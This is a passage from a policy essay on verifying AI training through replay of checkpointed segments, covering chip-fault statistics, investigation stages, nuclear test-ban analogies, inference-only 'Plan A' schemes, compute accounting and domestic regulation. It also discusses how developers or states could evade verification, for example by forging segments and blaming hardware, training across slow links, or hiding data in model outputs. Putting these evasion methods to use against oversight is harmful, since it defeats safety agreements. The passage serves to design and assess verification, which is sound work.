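Nobody knows the true rates, and 0.1% may be too low for the largest runs. Meta's figures, which Zheng and colleagues cite, imply that a chip silently produced wrong numbers about once every eight days on 16,000 GPUs. At the same rate per chip, a 100-day run on 100,000 chips would have about 75 such faults. If each fault affected a different segment of 100 steps, 0.9% of the segments would fail an exact replay. However, Meta counted only faults that interrupted training, and operators normally remove those errors from the final record by going back to an earlier checkpoint. The number of faults that go unnoticed is unknown.

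The 9% figure also treats every failure alike, although a cheat would probably produce several. Suppose the inspector replays 300 segments from each developer, and one developer in 100 has falsified 1% of its segments. The overall share of false segments is still one in 10,000, but the number of failures now matters a great deal:

| Failures in 300 replays | Chance that the developer is cheating |
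|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5% |
| 2 | 6% |
| 3 | 40% |
| 4 | 88% |

A single failure makes this kind of cheating less likely than the original 1%, because such cheating would usually cause about three failures. The calculation assumes that honest failures are independent, but one defective chip or unrecorded update could cause all four failures, so the inspector has to look for a common cause first. A forger who needs only one false segment would never produce a cluster of failures.

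### Replaying the segment again

The inspector's cheapest response is to replay the segment on a second set of matched chips. If it requires a bitwise match, there are three possible outcomes:

- The second result matches the declared checkpoint. The first replay was wrong, probably because of a fault in the inspector's cluster. This clears the segment, since a false one would almost never match by accident.
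- The second result matches the first replay. The cause then lies in the original run, in its records, or in a mistake that both replays share.
- The second result matches neither. Something in the replay varies from one attempt to the next, and the inspector can't conclude anything until it finds out what.

If half of all honest failures disappear when the replay is repeated on other chips, a second failure raises the chance of cheating from 9% to 17%. If nine in ten disappear, the chance rises to 50%. A third or fourth replay adds little, because the remaining causes produce the same mismatch every time.

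Repeating a replay is riskier when the inspector allows a tolerance. A forgery that fails half the time has an 88% chance of passing at least one of three attempts, so the two sides should agree in advance on the number of attempts and how many must pass.

Two replays can share a mistake if the inspector uses the same wrong library version in both or changes the layout to fit a smaller cluster. When Zheng and colleagues ran the same training configuration on 64 and on 128 GPUs, changing the number of GPUs altered the loss more than a faulty GPU did. If another segment of the same run has already passed, the inspector can test its setup by replaying that segment.

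Neighbouring segments provide further evidence. Each replay starts from a declared checkpoint, so an isolated error in one segment does not make the next one fail. A cheat who trained on banned data for thousands of steps would cause failures in several consecutive segments. Suppose that at least one neighbour also fails in 80% of cheating cases and 20% of honest ones. After two failed replays of the original segment, a failure in a neighbour would raise the chance of cheating from 17% to 44%, and no failures in the neighbours would lower it to 5%. These percentages are illustrative. The pattern can also mislead, because an unrecorded software update would cause consecutive failures too, and a forger who joined two runs would cause only one.

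### Causes that repetition cannot remove

If a chip made an error during the original run, the declared checkpoint contains that error and every correct replay will disagree with it. The inspected party may be unable to show what happened, even if it still has the chip. Zheng and colleagues took GPUs they knew were defective and reran the work that had exposed the faults. The error recurred every time on some GPUs, but as rarely as once in 100 million attempts on others. Temperatures, clock speeds and error counters looked the same as on healthy chips. Two of the GPUs failed less often when software was added to record intermediate results, so examining a chip more closely can hide its fault.

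ByteDance engineers once started ten training runs from the same checkpoint on the same cluster. The loss jumped in six of them, at different points, and the other four looked normal. An inspector who saw only one of the normal runs might have concluded that the operator had invented the fault.

An honest party that blames a failed replay on a faulty GPU may be able to find evidence for this later, because Zheng and colleagues found that once a GPU starts making errors, it usually makes them more often over time. The two sides could seal the suspect GPU and run the same work on it for months. Another failure would support the party's explanation, though the absence of one would prove little.

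The pattern of wrong numbers may also help distinguish a hardware fault from undeclared training data. *The Anatomy of Silent Data Corruption* (Tung, Huang and colleagues, 2026) simulated permanent defects in the circuits of a data-centre GPU, using 63 small test programs. About half of the 600 million corrupted values had turned into zeros. Most of the rest were plausible-looking wrong numbers, and only 1% were infinities or invalid values that software can easily detect. The errors often appeared at regular intervals, such as every eighth or sixteenth position, because the chip processes data in groups. Undeclared training data would be unlikely to leave such a pattern in a gradient.

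An inspector would rarely see this pattern in a checkpoint, because later training steps spread the error through all the weights. To see it, the inspector would need the original faulty values, which healthy chips can't recreate and no one can recover from a hash. If the party had hashed every GPU's gradient at every step, as in the OPEN-1B run, the two sides could at least trace the mismatch to one chip. That would suggest a hardware fault, but a cheat could feed banned data through a single chip and blame the hardware.

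Software changes are easier to prove. If the party says it updated a library halfway through the run, the inspector can replay the segment with the new version, and a bitwise match confirms the explanation. The same test works if a broken network link changed the order in which the chips added their gradients, provided someone recorded the new order.

A lost log can be hard to replace. If the only missing entry is which of four kernels was used, the inspector can try all four. If the missing entries cover 20 separate choices with two options each, there are over a million combinations, and the party that declared the run may never be able to prove its account.

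### Excuses and accusations

According to Cankaya, ambiguous failures could ruin an agreement in two opposite ways. If the inspector accepts every claim of a malfunction, cheating becomes less risky. If the inspector treats every technical fault as a deliberate violation, false alarms will soon destroy the agreement. Cankaya cites the overconfident assessment of Iraq's weapons of mass destruction to illustrate the danger of acting on ambiguous technical evidence.

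Accepting excuses for failed replays can greatly weaken deterrence. Suppose a cheat has a 95% chance of failing a replay. If punishment always follows a failure, a loss of about a twentieth of the possible gain is enough to deter cheating. If the inspector accepts nine out of ten excuses, the chance of punishment drops to 9.5%, and the loss has to be nearly ten times the gain.

An explanation for a failed replay, such as a faulty chip or an unrecorded update, deserves more weight if the inspected party reported the problem before the inspector selected that segment for replay. The inspector should still replay some of the reported segments, because otherwise a dishonest party could report every false segment as a malfunction.

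### Stages of an investigation

Baker and colleagues propose responses to ambiguous evidence that become more demanding at each stage:

1. **Ask for clarification.** A permanent commission of technical experts could discuss the finding, as studies of arms control have recommended. A failure caused by a software update might go no further.
2. **Investigate the doubtful area.** The inspector could replay more segments of the run, inspect more chips at the site and interview more of its staff. The International Atomic Energy Agency does something similar when it counts all the material in a nuclear facility again, which is slow and expensive. The expense gives the inspected party a reason to keep good records.
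3. **Use more intrusive methods.** The checking programs could report more than "passed" or "failed". More people could also examine the declaration, starting with the party's own employees and ending with inspectors who read its code.
4. **Pause the computers.** In an extreme case, the inspector could demand that the party switch off some or all of its AI clusters during the investigation.
5. **Impose part of a penalty.** The other parties could apply a reduced penalty, or the full penalty with some probability. This would discourage a party from building a serious violation out of many doubtful incidents.

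The later stages are hard to justify after one failed replay. At $2 an hour per chip, pausing 100,000 chips for a week would cost about $34 million. If the chance of cheating after one failed replay is 9%, about ten out of eleven parties given a partial penalty would be innocent. Even the third stage is a problem, because an inspector who wants to see the code has a reason to report false failures. The inspected party must therefore be able to repeat the replay on its own machines before it reveals anything more.

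Cankaya wants the two sides to agree in advance on a procedure for investigating failed replays, and to test the system to learn what typically causes false alarms. Cankaya also wants the procedure to always attribute the failure to either technical error or malice. This may be impossible after a single chip fault that leaves no other trace. It seems more realistic to allow a third verdict, "unexplained", and to limit how many a party may receive.

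Setting the limit on unexplained failures means trading false accusations against missed cheating. With 3,000 replays a year and an honest failure rate of 0.1%, an honest party that could explain none of its failures would exceed a limit of three in 35% of years. Raising the limit to eight would cut this to 0.4%, but a cheat that had falsified one segment in 750 would then exceed it in only 27% of years. If better records and fault detection lowered the honest failure rate to 0.01%, the limit could be two. An honest party would still exceed it in only 0.4% of years, and the same cheat would exceed it in 80%. Preventing honest failures may therefore improve detection more than extra replays would.

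The inspector also has to establish who was responsible. A company might have deceived its government, or a customer might have deceived the cloud provider that rented out the chips. Baker and colleagues suggest requiring providers and governments to report violations that they could reasonably be expected to notice before a foreign inspector does. If a provider or government failed to report such a violation, that would suggest it was involved.

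An investigation also has to finish while its result is still useful. At 28 hours per segment, the 1,000-chip cluster in the earlier example would need almost 13 days to repeat one segment and check ten neighbours. Daley (2026) points out in *Proving the Negative* that detecting a forbidden run after someone has trained and copied the model still provides information, but comes too late to serve as a warning.

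### The dispute over test-ban inspections

In early 1963, the United States and the Soviet Union were negotiating a ban on all nuclear tests. Seismographs could not always distinguish an underground explosion from an earthquake, so inspectors would sometimes have to visit the site. The Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev offered three inspections a year, while the United States wanted seven. Daley explains that each number reflected how much uncertainty a government was willing to accept, not a technical calculation. Inspections also created opportunities for spying. The treaty signed later that year did not cover underground tests.

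Setting a limit on unexplained replay failures would involve a similar political choice. Experiments can measure how often honestly declared segments fail, but governments have to decide how many false accusations to risk and how much cheating to tolerate.

Daley also warns that opponents of an agreement can exploit real technical doubts. A nuclear test in a large underground cavity produces a weaker seismic signal. Critics of a test ban assumed the conditions most favourable to a cheat and argued that any remaining chance of evasion was unacceptable, while supporters stressed how hard it would be to hide a test this way. Opponents of an AI treaty could use silent chip faults in the same way. Daley recommends joint tests based on threats agreed beforehand, with independent repetition and published ranges of uncertainty. An international group of scientists spent two decades on comparable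 work for the later Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, and that pace is probably too slow for AI.

Nuclear specialists also advise against designing verification around the worst case. *Trust, but P(verify)* (Panda and McKeon, 2026) argues that the main obstacles to nuclear verification have been political rather than technical. Cankaya, by contrast, deliberately assumes that a government and all its companies are working together to cheat, with the best available hacking skills. That assumption makes sense for designing an audit room, where one leak could expose a company's secrets, but it is a poor basis for interpreting a failed replay, because an adversary that skilled could have caused any malfunction.

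### What should count as a breach

A treaty would work better if a mismatch obliged the party to cooperate with an investigation than if it counted as a breach. Counting every mismatch as a breach would be simple, but at three false alarms a year, an honest party would be in breach at least once in 95% of years.

A stricter rule, like the one in Cankaya's audit design, can be reasonable for missing records because the party can largely prevent losses by keeping copies. With two copies of each file, each with an independent 0.1% chance of being lost, the chance of losing both is one in a million. Over 3,000 requests, an honest party would have a 0.3% chance of being unable to produce a requested file. The copies have to be in different buildings, or one fire could destroy both. The treaty also has to list the required records precisely, because a developer may not realise that a small setting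 affects the result.

Baker and colleagues note that the treaty could define refusal to cooperate as a procedural violation in itself, as well as treating it as a sign of guilt. There is a nuclear precedent for this, since Panda describes failure to submit to the International Atomic Energy Agency's safeguards as noncompliance.

A party that doesn't explain a mismatch may be unable to, rather than unwilling. If its chip failed once, it could hand over every log and the chip itself and still have no answer. The treaty should therefore require specific actions, such as producing the records, allowing a second replay and preserving the hardware, each by a deadline. It must also limit what the inspector may demand at each stage, so that a party can decline to reveal its source code over a single mismatch without breaching the treaty.

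## Regulatory and treaty proposals that rely on replay

No law or treaty in force appears to require replay. It features in proposals for slowing or limiting AI development, most of them written with an agreement between the United States and China in mind. The proposals differ in what replay has to establish, and so in how much they depend on it working.

### What treaty proposals ask of replay

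Shavit's scheme depends on replay the most. If forgers could reliably pass the replay check, the inspector would have hashes from the chips but no way to interpret them.

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* proposes a narrower use of replay, to help show that a known data centre isn't carrying out a training run above an agreed size. As part of compute accounting, the inspector re-runs some of the declared work to check the operator's register of chip use, and mainly needs to know how much computing that work took. The re-running would happen in a data centre that both sides trust, which the report calls "a tall order" and lists among the things that have to be started early. The report also warns against exempting small sites, because several groups of about 5,000 chips could carry out a large run together.

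Baker and colleagues propose six layers of verification. One does compute accounting, using replay along with power meters and similar sensors. Two others are security features inside the chips and network taps between them, and the remaining three depend on people: whistleblower programmes, staff interviews and national intelligence. In principle, each layer would be enough by itself if fully built, but the network taps and the sensors both need small clusters that the two sides can guard together, so failing to build those clusters would weaken both layers. The three layers that depend on people could start soonest, but nobody knows how well they would work against a state that chooses its accomplices carefully.

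Cankaya aims to do more than limit total computing. The system would let inspectors confirm that a data centre runs only approved models, and only for permitted uses. *There is no need for mutually trusted chips*, which defends the same kind of design, argues that checking totals is not enough to stop covert development. Inspectors who know how much compute was used to train a model, or what share of chips was used for training, still know little about what the model learned or what people are using it for.

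| Proposal | What replay would establish | Who would run it, and where | What else has to hold |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* | The register of chip use is accurate | The inspector, in a data centre both sides trust | Inspectors know where the chips are, including those at small sites |
| Baker and colleagues | The declared work is real and reproducible | Clusters that both sides guard | Meters can measure total use, and tests can detect code or data built to fool a replay |
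| Cankaya | Each sampled piece of work used an approved model in a permitted way | Both sides, on their own machines in a sealed room | Taps cover every link out of the cluster |
| Shavit | A large run followed its declared code and data | A neutral cluster | Chips log snapshots, and the chipmaker does not help the cheat |

*Verification for International AI Governance* (2025), a report from the University of Oxford, compares several possible agreements and ways to verify them, under deliberately pessimistic assumptions about technology and politics. These assumptions help identify methods that would still work if the parties were on bad terms, but they can also make verification look harder than it needs to be.

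Under a draft agreement published in November 2025, a coalition led by the United States and China would restrict not only the scale of training but also research that advances dangerous capabilities, while today's AI services stayed available. The parties would set the training limits in FLOP, track chips and verify how the chips are used. Inspectors would mostly replay small permitted runs and ordinary answers to users, because a ban like this would leave no declared frontier runs to check. Replay would be less helpful for verifying the research restrictions, since a new idea may need only a few small experiments and some can be worked out on paper.

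### Whether to verify inference first

In July 2026, the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* set out a policy called Plan A, in which humanity delays superintelligence (AI that is smarter than people in every way) until 2040. Plan A would start by verifying that monitored chips only run finished models, and would verify training later. In the first stage, inspectors would approve a set of model weights and the code for running them, then re-run a sample of the data centre's work to confirm that its outputs came from those models.

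Lui (2026) criticizes this order in *Why we shouldn't go all-in for inference-only verification*, warning against putting most technical and political effort into inference-only checks. Lui doesn't call these checks useless or recommend trying to verify training directly.

Inference is technically easier to verify than training. An inspector can check one answer with little input and computing, whereas a single training step may involve 100,000 chips. Cankaya has reproduced answers bit for bit on several kinds of Nvidia chip, but nobody has done the same for a frontier training run. A ban on training also lets the inspector use crude physical limits that would be impossible if some training were allowed.

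One such limit is on the data that can enter or leave a group of chips. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* gives the example of 128 chips with fast links to one another but only a slow link to everything else. Text needs very little capacity. Suppose the slow link carries 10 megabytes per second. Sending a gradient for a trillion-weight model, at one byte per weight, would take

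10¹² bytes / 10⁷ bytes per second = 10⁵ seconds

or about 28 hours, compared with the 10 seconds that a whole training step takes in the earlier example.

A cheat would respond by communicating less. The training run for Covenant-72B, a model with 72 billion weights, exchanged updates only every 30 steps and compressed them by a factor of 146. If that worked for a trillion weights, each round would take five minutes of calculation, then 46 minutes to send an update of about 27 gigabytes. Training would be about ten times slower than normal, but still possible. Nobody has shown that such methods work across the thousands of groups that a frontier run would need, but a treaty can't rely on their failing.

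How much training must be slowed depends on how many chips are hidden elsewhere. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* describes a plan to put at least 98.5% of China's chips in sites that American auditors can inspect. If the other 1.5% were used for training without restrictions, they would contribute as much as the monitored chips would after a slowdown of about 66-fold. After only a tenfold slowdown, the monitored chips would still contribute more than six times as much as the hidden ones, so the inspector would need further measures. Once the slowdown exceeds a few hundredfold, extra effort would do more good if it went into finding the hidden chips.

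Plan A therefore combines the slow links with memory wipes and replay. *Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training?* suggests that any one of several measures would probably make training infeasible with current algorithms. Two of them are:

- Wiping memory every few minutes, so that nobody can finish copying a new checkpoint to the machines that would use it. Amodo Design's current method would need about 43 minutes for one tray of chips even without its disks.
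- Re-running outputs closely enough to push hidden communication below 0.01%. If that is a share of the text leaving the data centre, the 0.1 bits per token that Cankaya and colleagues estimated is almost 60 times too much, since a choice among 200,000 tokens carries about 17.6 bits.

Both gaps are large, although exactly repeatable software could close most of the second.

A drawback of an inference-only agreement is that it would stop all training. Lui notes that verifying training is arguably more demanding but would let some of it continue. Under a complete ban, a hospital couldn't adapt a model to its own records, and a developer that discovered a dangerous flaw in a model couldn't train a corrected version. Researchers studying how to make models safer would also lose many of their experiments. The parties could allow exceptions, but someone would then have to verify that the training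 done under each exception matched its declared purpose.

In *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, Lifland (2026) argues that delaying training runs without slowing research into better algorithms creates a "software overhang", a buildup of unused improvements. AI could then advance suddenly when training resumes, and someone could steal the improvements in the meantime. An agreement that permits inference leaves researchers free to use powerful finished models to develop better algorithms.

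David (in Somerville) expects that, without verification tools, a treaty to pause training today would probably mean shutting down data centres and relying on inspectors and satellites. Verification would allow the data centres to run again. An agreement that lets a billion people keep using existing models would be less disruptive than a shutdown, and the tools for it are closer to being ready.

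**Lead time** is the hardest of the three to assess. *Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training?* guesses that the measures might take around a year to put in place, and that a developer would need at least another year to get round them, if that is possible at all. Governments could use that time to build something better. But the estimate assumes no rapid research by AI systems, and such research is one of the main reasons people want an agreement.

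Verifying inference and verifying training both require taps, hashes, sealed rooms and repeatable software. Verifying training also requires stored checkpoints, a way to reproduce gradients on other chips, a record of how thousands of chips combined their results, and tests for false transcripts. Work on inference checks produces none of these, so it makes sense to deploy those checks first but develop the tools for training at the same time. If governments wait until a halt is in force to develop these tools, they may have to choose between prolonging the halt and allowing training they can't check.

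### Accounts of how companies use their chips

In November 2026, several of Plan A's authors proposed a more modest first step for AI companies. Lifland wants companies to report regularly how much of their computing power they use for research on more capable AI, for safety research and for serving customers, and wants outside auditors to check the reports. Lifland argues that nearly every plan for slowing AI, short of switching the chips off, needs this kind of reporting. A company could use chips that no auditor monitors to break even a rule that seems unrelated to computing, such as a waiting period before staff may use a new model.

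Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, describe how the accounts would work:

1. The company logs every job, with the type of chip, the time and the hours used. For research, the log includes the owner, the code and the datasets, and links to any other jobs that this one started.
2. The company converts the hours on different chips to a common unit. AI systems and staff then sort the jobs by whether they make models more capable.
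3. It publishes the totals, perhaps every two weeks, with an estimate of the error and short descriptions of about 30 projects from the category that supposedly doesn't make models more capable. The projects are drawn at random in proportion to the computing they used.
4. An outside auditor verifies the report.

In an invented example, a company without restrictions uses about two-thirds of its computing to make models more capable and about a fifth to serve customers. Under a slowdown, the share for development falls to 20% and the share for customers rises to 51%. Unlike a ban on training, a slowdown would let the company keep developing models, though more slowly, and would leave it with more computing to sell.

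The 30 projects, like a sample of 30 training segments, would almost certainly include some misclassified work if such work made up a tenth of the computing in the supposedly harmless category, but probably not if it made up only 1%. Sampling a project is useful only if its description is true. An engineer could describe an experiment on faster learning as a safety test, and the auditor would have only the logged code and data to check that description against.

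Replay could show whether the code and data produced the declared result. Someone would also have to judge what the research was for, because a run with accurate records might still be misclassified. The proposed log would be a useful start on a training transcript, but it doesn't list checkpoints. To replay a few segments of a long run, an auditor would need the company to save checkpoints as well, and to use software that gives repeatable results from the beginning. This would let the auditor check much more while adding little to the log.

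Dean and Larsen concede that their basic method isn't robust enough to verify a slowdown, because a real slowdown would give companies strong reasons to cheat. With additional measures, they think auditors could limit the error to about 6%. If that means 6% of all the company's computing, a reported 20% for capabilities research might really be 26%. That would still be far below two-thirds, so auditors could use the accounts to confirm the slowdown.

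The same margin is much too wide for a limit on individual runs. For a company with a million H100s, 6% is 60,000 chips. At a third of their peak speed, these could perform about 6 × 10²⁶ FLOP in a year, some 60 times the European Union's threshold for systemic risk. This supports the argument in *There is no need for mutually trusted chips* against relying on totals alone, at least between rival states that fear a secret project, though a regulator that wants to slow an industry down can tolerate the error.

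### Domestic regulation

Many of the difficulties in the treaty proposals come from assuming that a government is helping to hide the violation. A domestic regulator has its government's support. It can require companies to keep a training transcript, fine them for losing it, question engineers under oath, inspect without notice and order the chipmaker to help. The replay still has to work against a dishonest company, but a company has fewer accomplices than a government, less ability to tamper with chips and more to lose in court.

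That makes it practical for the regulator to take control of some of the company's own machines for a few days and replay training on them, instead of buying matching chips. Neither side would need an emulator or a chip that it distrusts. In Dean and Larsen's example, 7% of the company's computing is idle. On a cluster of 100,000 chips, that would be 7,000 chips, enough to replay the earlier example of 30 segments of 100 steps in about five days. Some of the idle share is broken machines and racks that aren't yet in use, so two weeks may be more realistic.

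Trade secrets would remain a problem, but a company can sue a regulator that mishandles its files. A government that can see what every large cluster is doing could also use that knowledge to favour some companies over others. Baker and colleagues warn that verification could concentrate information and power, and suggest requiring several parties to approve any enforcement.

In *How to pace the US frontier*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) think it may be good to start with rules in the United States and extend them abroad later, the reverse of the order in Plan A. They respond to the usual objection, that China would overtake the United States, by arguing that a domestic slowdown would also slow China, because Chinese companies would have weaker American models to learn from and less advanced methods to steal. This argument probably holds for companies that depend on American work,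 but it is less convincing for a developer that already makes its own advances. Lifland and colleagues wrote the proposals in about a week and describe them as tentative.

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* says that the US government could control the frontier through domestic regulation alone, at least for a while, if American export controls and strong security kept other countries well behind. It also names domestic rules and weaker adversaries as a priority for further research, since most work so far has concentrated on the hardest case.

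*Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing* (annawang, 2026) proposes a simple rule that could prepare for replay. A company would have to file a hash of a new model's weights with an auditor, then wait before its staff could use the model for anything except safety testing. The wait would start at ten days and might grow to 90. In an emergency, the auditor could release one named checkpoint early, for instance a corrected model needed to deal with a harmful one.

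The rule doesn't require anyone to re-run training. But because the company would file hashes throughout a run, the auditor would have a dated series of commitments that the company couldn't change later. If the company also stored the optimizer state and ordered data, the auditor could replay the training between two filings. To enforce the waiting period, the auditor could re-run a sample of the staff's requests and confirm that the answers came from a model that had completed the waiting period.

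Export rules fall between domestic regulation and international treaties. The United States restricts sales of advanced chips to whole countries, which also blocks harmless uses. Baker and colleagues suggest that sellers could regain some of that trade if inspectors could verify how buyers used the chips. The seller's government could make inspection a condition of the licence, but the chips would be in a country whose government might help the buyer cheat, so replay would need nearly all the precautions of a treaty.

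### What the law requires now

Existing rules rely on companies to report their own training compute. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues observe that laws increasingly use this figure to determine which models need extra oversight, but that authorities have no technical way to verify it. The European Union's AI Act is the clearest example of such a law.

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) also begins with disclosure. As GovAI's *Trust but Verify* (2026) explains, the law leaves companies to design their own ways of managing risk and to publish the evidence, while giving government bodies a role in verifying their claims. That role might one day include replay, but repeating a training run would take much more than the ability to question a company's claims about it.

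Dean and Larsen would start by having companies include the proposed accounts in the safety frameworks that SB 53 requires. They want to move to financial disclosures or a dedicated law as soon as possible, so that a false report brings a serious penalty. A similar route could work for training transcripts. Regulators could first require companies to file hashes and keep records, which takes little computing, and add replays once inspectors have the chips and staff. The filing and record-keeping requirement is more urgent because records that companies don't keep can't be recovered later.

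### How ready the tools are

The engineering is in the hands of a few small teams. Perrigo (2026), in *The People Building a Way to Slow Down the AI Race*, an article for the magazine TIME, describes a small group of engineers working on technology that could make a slowdown possible. Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China* gives three examples of claims that the tools should be able to confirm:

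- Certain chips are only running finished models.
- The model on those chips is a specific one that has passed certain tests.
- Training is following agreed code and data.

Amodo's pilot on a rack of Nvidia H200s combines network taps with DiFR, a technique for checking a model's answers, so it will provide better evidence about the first two claims than about the third. For training, the best evidence still comes from OPEN-1B and from companies such as ByteDance and DeepSeek, which made their runs repeatable for other reasons. Nobody has yet combined repeatable training with taps, a sealed room and an inspector who expects to be deceived.

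Estimates of the time needed vary with the task:

| Source | Task | Estimate |
|---|---|---|
| *Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training?* | Measures that make training impractical | About a year |
| Astral Codex Ten | Monitoring data centres under Plan A | 1–2 years |
| *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* | Re-running part of the declared work | 1–5 years |
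| Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues | A first deployable system for proving training without revealing it | About 3 years |

The figure of one to five years dates from November 2024, so the earliest date has already passed and the latest is at the end of 2029. The blogger behind Astral Codex Ten has recommended grants to organisations building the Plan A tools, and may be more hopeful than an outsider. All these figures assume that someone pays for the work. Even if a prototype worked, the two governments would still have to examine it, attack it and agree to install it.

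Political interest in verification has grown faster than the tools for it. On 28 July 2026, employees of the leading AI companies published an open letter asking the US government to support an international effort to build tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development. The think tank IFP, which puts the number of signatories at over 1,300, recommends that the United States use its existing AI dialogue with China to prepare verification measures, and that national AI institutes jointly build technical capacity.

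*US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026), a study by Chinese and Western researchers published by the Safe AI Forum, offers a possible agenda for such talks. The researchers discuss how to turn broad goals into specific claims that someone can check. They group the methods into oversight, proofs and infrastructure, and treat the three as complementary. They caution that the methods vary in maturity and that finding arrangements acceptable to both countries will take more research, testing and contact with the authorities and industry. Joint work on replay could still begin well before a treaty. For example, the two countries could train a small harmless model on each other's chips and compare the results.

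### Inspectors instead of instruments

Some supporters of a slowdown would welcome tools that protect every secret from a hostile state, but think governments don't have to wait for them. AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* proposes "Whole-Lab Inspection", in which American and Chinese inspectors would work inside the leading AI companies. The inspectors would have broad physical access and could read the companies' messages, work logs, code and records of chip use, largely through monitoring systems the companies already run.

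People with that much access could catch things that replay misses, such as a conversation about an undeclared project. They could also ask why a team was running an experiment, which comparing checkpoints cannot reveal. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* likewise finds that more physical access can often substitute for missing technology.

Each government would have to let its main rival read its companies' most valuable secrets. Those secrets might matter less if the two countries had agreed to stop frontier development altogether, since neither could use them in a new large run without breaking the agreement. But if they had agreed only to slow down, each stolen idea would help the other side immediately.

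Governments in a crisis might accept inspections this intrusive. In calmer conditions they are more likely to agree to inspections that reveal less, and replay is useful mainly because it makes those possible. Inspectors could start with broad access and give some of it up as replay proved reliable, so an agreement could come into force before the tools were finished. Companies would then have a strong interest in making their training repeatable, because inspectors would stop reading their messages once they could rely on replay.
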